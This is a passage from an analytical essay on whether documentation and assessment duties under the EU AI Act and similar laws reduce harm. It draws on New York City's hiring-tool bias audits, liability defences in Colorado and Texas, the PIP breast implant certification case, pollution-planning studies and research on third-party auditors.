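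The defences are narrow. Complying with the law excuses a manufacturer only if the law itself caused the defect. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. It generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from a software update under its control.

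Documents can therefore hurt a company's case as well as help it. For example, a signed test report might find that the robot failed to notice kneeling people, and a later email might approve the launch. The company would have been safer in court if nobody had written either, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend vague language, much like the bland references that Power described. But leaving things out is also risky, because a missing test report may breach the AI Act and a company that withholds evidence faces the presumption of defect.

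### American defences for following a framework

Some American legislators have gone further and offered companies a legal defence in return for good procedures. Colorado's act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A court would presume they had done so if they carried out the act's documentation and assessment duties. They also had a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and followed a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

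This defence offered limited protection, though it seems to invite symbolic compliance. It applied only when the state's attorney general sued under the act, so it did not protect an employer from an applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law. In 2025, legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and they then moved to replace it with a narrower law. The act is therefore more useful as an example of how to design such a defence than as a guide to Colorado's current rules.

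A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a similar defence. A company can use it if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's framework. The law prohibits only intentional AI discrimination, so the supermarket would probably not need the defence. A federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would give developers more protection. It would shield them from many civil claims over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers publish documents describing each model and how it is meant to behave.

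Such defences can do some good, because a company that loses in court whether or not it tests its product has less reason to test. Texas and Colorado both rewarded companies for finding their own mistakes. The benefit depends largely on what the company has to prove, since a defence that requires it to fix a fault encourages repairs more than one that only requires it to publish a document.

### Why keep records at all?

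Defenders of the Act's paperwork can reply that nobody can investigate a tool without records. By the time the newspaper calls, the provider may have updated the software several times, and the engineer who chose the training data may have left. The documentation would let an investigator find out which version ranked the applicants and what the company knew about it.

The applicant has no general right to see these files. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected candidate could not demand to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. Under the AI Act she can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role in the decision. The amended Act also lets equality bodies request the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and obtain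 it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Equality bodies keep any existing powers to ask a company directly. The logs may no longer exist when they are needed, because a company may delete them after six months and a pattern in hiring may take a year to become visible.

Kretschmer and colleagues would rely less on duties set in advance and more on liability. They argue that companies will "game the system" if the law prescribes specific steps, but will have a reason to prevent harmful results by whatever means work if they must pay for them. They would divide responsibility according to what caused the harm. If the job market changed and a hiring tool's data became stale, the developer would be liable. If applicants learned to fill their CVs with phrases that the tool scored highly, and the developer kept updating the tool with its users' data, the developer and the deployer would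 share liability. For systems in continuous use, they would replace the Act's high-risk rules with a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly. A developer could not pass this duty to its customers by contract.

This would defeat most of the defences in the supermarket case, since neither company could avoid liability by showing that it had followed the steps. But liability works only if victims sue, and a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that a tool ranked her unfairly. Her loss may also be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, even if the tool has treated thousands of women the same way. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

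Kretschmer and colleagues would also let developers escape liability only if they sufficiently disclosed their inputs, such as training data. Their alternative would therefore still require documentation, but people with a reason to look for faults would be more likely to read it.

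## What evidence is there that such duties reduce harm?

Nobody can yet measure whether the AI Act's high-risk duties reduce harm, because they don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products. The best available evidence comes from other laws that made companies audit hiring software, obtain certificates for medical devices or plan how to pollute less.

If assessments reduce harm, some companies should respond to them by changing, withdrawing or never launching a system, and fewer people should be hurt than without the law. If assessments mainly provide a defence, companies will produce more documents while their systems change little. Counts of reported incidents alone are a poor guide to which is happening, since a company that starts testing its tool for bias will discover problems it used to miss.

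### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, is the closest thing so far to a trial of the Act's duties. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

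The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.5. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to correct the disparity. Other discrimination law still applies, so a rejected woman could use the published figure in a lawsuit, which gives the employer a reason not to publish it.

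For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these disclosures in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Even among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, only 14 had published a report.

The roughly 95% of employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided, perhaps correctly, that its tool falls outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not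 apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't count the employers that have failed to comply.

Their sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so a survey of warehouses or supermarkets might turn out differently.

One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This kind of change in conduct would count in the law's favour, but it is unclear whether it helped applicants. The human recruiters who replaced the software might be more biased than it was, and the law does not require anyone to audit the recruiters.

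Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the rule, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which could be much less than the cost of a discrimination case. Publishing a bad result increases the employer's secondary risk, even if it reduces the primary risk to applicants.

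Later audits looked worse. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier count, since a single audit reports many ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8. The finding also shows that some employers publish unfavourable results.

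Many of the audits were also too weak to show whether a tool discriminates. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, and a milder one gave 28%. Some auditors tested tools on invented data, including scores from a random number generator. Employers could also pool their data, so an employer might rely on an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

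Companies advertised the results despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. This comes close to purely symbolic compliance, because a customer could quote the vendor's assurance in its own defence without learning whether the tool was fair.

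Neither research team could measure whether the law reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, but found a successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Auditors had also changed which data they used, so a better ratio might reflect different data rather than a fairer tool.

### Waiting for complaints

The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had not used its own formal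 procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so this review could not catch an employer that had published nothing. The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose consulting firm conducts bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer.

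The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. Both points may be sincere, but an agency that receives few complaints will see little evidence of a problem, and it can then cite that to justify not acting. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. This fits Hood's category of abstinence well, because by not looking for cases the department avoids decisions it might get wrong.

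DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement by having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their bias audits and fix any gaps. Privilege generally keeps a lawyer's advice out of court. An employer that followed DLA Piper's recommendation might fix a discriminatory tool, and it would also have a better chance of keeping the findings confidential.

Enforcement may now improve. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decisions. If the department starts demanding audits from employers that have published nothing, researchers will be able to tell which of them had no duty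 to publish and which were evading the law.

Until then, Local Law 144 is better evidence of what employers do when nobody checks than of what bias audits can achieve. The AI Act is stricter in several ways. Employers have less room to decide that its rules don't apply, because a ranking tool isn't exempt just because a recruiter makes the final decision. A provider that learns its system breaks the rules must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. But these advantages depend on national authorities having enough staff to enforce the rules.

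### The PIP breast implants

European product safety law has a longer record than AI regulation, and its best-known failure involved a notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark. The notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. It didn't test the implants or inspect PIP's business records. PIP was filling many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for medical use. By the time French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

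Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it had used the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that national law determines whether patients can claim damages from a negligent notified body.

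Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2018, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned a ruling that had cleared TÜV, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the company had been negligent. Following the prescribed steps therefore protected TÜV from liability in Germany but not in France.

A single scandal cannot show how well certification works overall, because it doesn't count the dangerous implants that manufacturers never launched, knowing they would fail an assessment. PIP also deceived its assessor, and its founder went to prison for fraud, whereas most faults in AI systems probably come from carelessness or ignorance. An honest provider that reviews its own work may find some of those faults.

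Still, most providers of high-risk AI will have less outside scrutiny than PIP, which had to hide its silicone from TÜV. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, assesses itself. An outside assessor would find software easier to check than implants. It could send a hiring tool thousands of invented CVs in an afternoon and compare the scores, but only if it had access and chose to test the tool instead of reading the provider's documentation.

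EU legislators reached a similar conclusion about medical devices. Since the scandal, they have required notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years.

### Plans that cut pollution

The strongest evidence for such duties comes from American factories. During the 1990s, 14 states required plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how they would reduce pollution. Under this approach, described in *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), each plant must review its production and write its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, and the government dictates neither the means nor the end. The AI Act's risk management duty works in much the same way.

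Bennear compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in states with planning laws and some in states without, before and after the laws took effect. Pollution was falling across the country anyway, so without the plants in other states she would have attributed the whole decline to the laws. Plants under the planning laws cut their reported toxic releases by nearly 30% more than she would have expected without the laws. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place. She could detect the effect for about six years after a state adopted its law, but not after that.

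So a duty to write a plan can change what a company does even if nobody tells it what the plan should contain. One likely explanation is that managers had never looked closely at their waste, and some remedies saved money, since a plant that spills less solvent buys less of it. Once managers had made the cheap changes, there was less to gain from another round of planning. AI providers might follow a similar pattern. A company that tests its hiring tool for the first time may find a fault that an engineer can fix in a day, but later assessments may amount to updating the same file.

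The plants reported their own releases, which makes the size of the effect less certain. They also had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount of it. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline might be due to plants that no longer had to report. These plants may have become cleaner, but their remaining pollution no longer appears in the data.

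Another study of the state programmes and a federal law of 1990, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution. A working-paper version of the study warns that closer monitoring may raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. If regulators can't, plants may simply under-report their releases.

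Measuring the harm from AI is harder than weighing chemicals. No public database records how many women a hiring tool has wrongly rejected. Researchers will also lack Bennear's comparison group, because the AI Act applies in every member state. They might instead compare systems that went on sale shortly before the December 2027 deadline, and so were exempt from the duties, with similar systems that went on sale shortly after it. This comparison would be imperfect, because a provider that expects its tool to fail an assessment has a reason to launch it early.

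### Who does the checking

A self-assessment can find only the harms that the assessor knows how to look for. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts about systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Many interviewees knew how to assess data protection, and some also considered discrimination, but few had a systematic way to assess other rights. They often relied on human oversight to limit harm. The interviews took place before the duties applied, so assessments may improve with standards and guidance.

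Better records would at least help others check AI systems. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) list poor documentation among the main obstacles to AI audits, and say it arises because developers often regard documentation as slow and optional work. Auditors who don't know where the training data came from cannot easily tell whether the data is biased. Verma and colleagues also note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outsiders give these audits little credit.

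Hiring an auditor doesn't fully solve this problem. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a change in policy. They count an auditor as internal if it has a contract with the company it examines, so New York's "independent" auditors would be internal. External auditors are freer to publish their findings, but they struggle to get access to the systems and may face retaliation from the company.

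Outside audits have changed AI systems even without a legal duty. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

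This is better evidence of changed systems than anything from New York, although the comparison involves only five companies. The named companies knew which test they would be judged on and may have improved their software mainly for that test. More accurate face analysis can also cause new harm if, for example, the police use it to watch more people. But the companies had a reason to improve their software, because anyone could repeat the test and publish the result.

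A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the accuracy of an audit depends on who pays the auditor. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other auditors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

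The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Gujarat's regulator could also impose heavy penalties, including closing a plant, which gave factories a reason to care whether readings were honest. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider that needs a notified body usually chooses and pays it.

National authorities could still supply much of what New York's system lacked. The Act entitles them to see a high-risk system's documentation and training data. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether a system has violated fundamental rights, a body that protects those rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. The authority can then order the provider to fix the system or withdraw it. If a hiring tool marks down mothers, for example, the authority could test it with pairs of CVs that differ only in a gap in employment, and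 repeat the test after the provider says it has fixed the problem.
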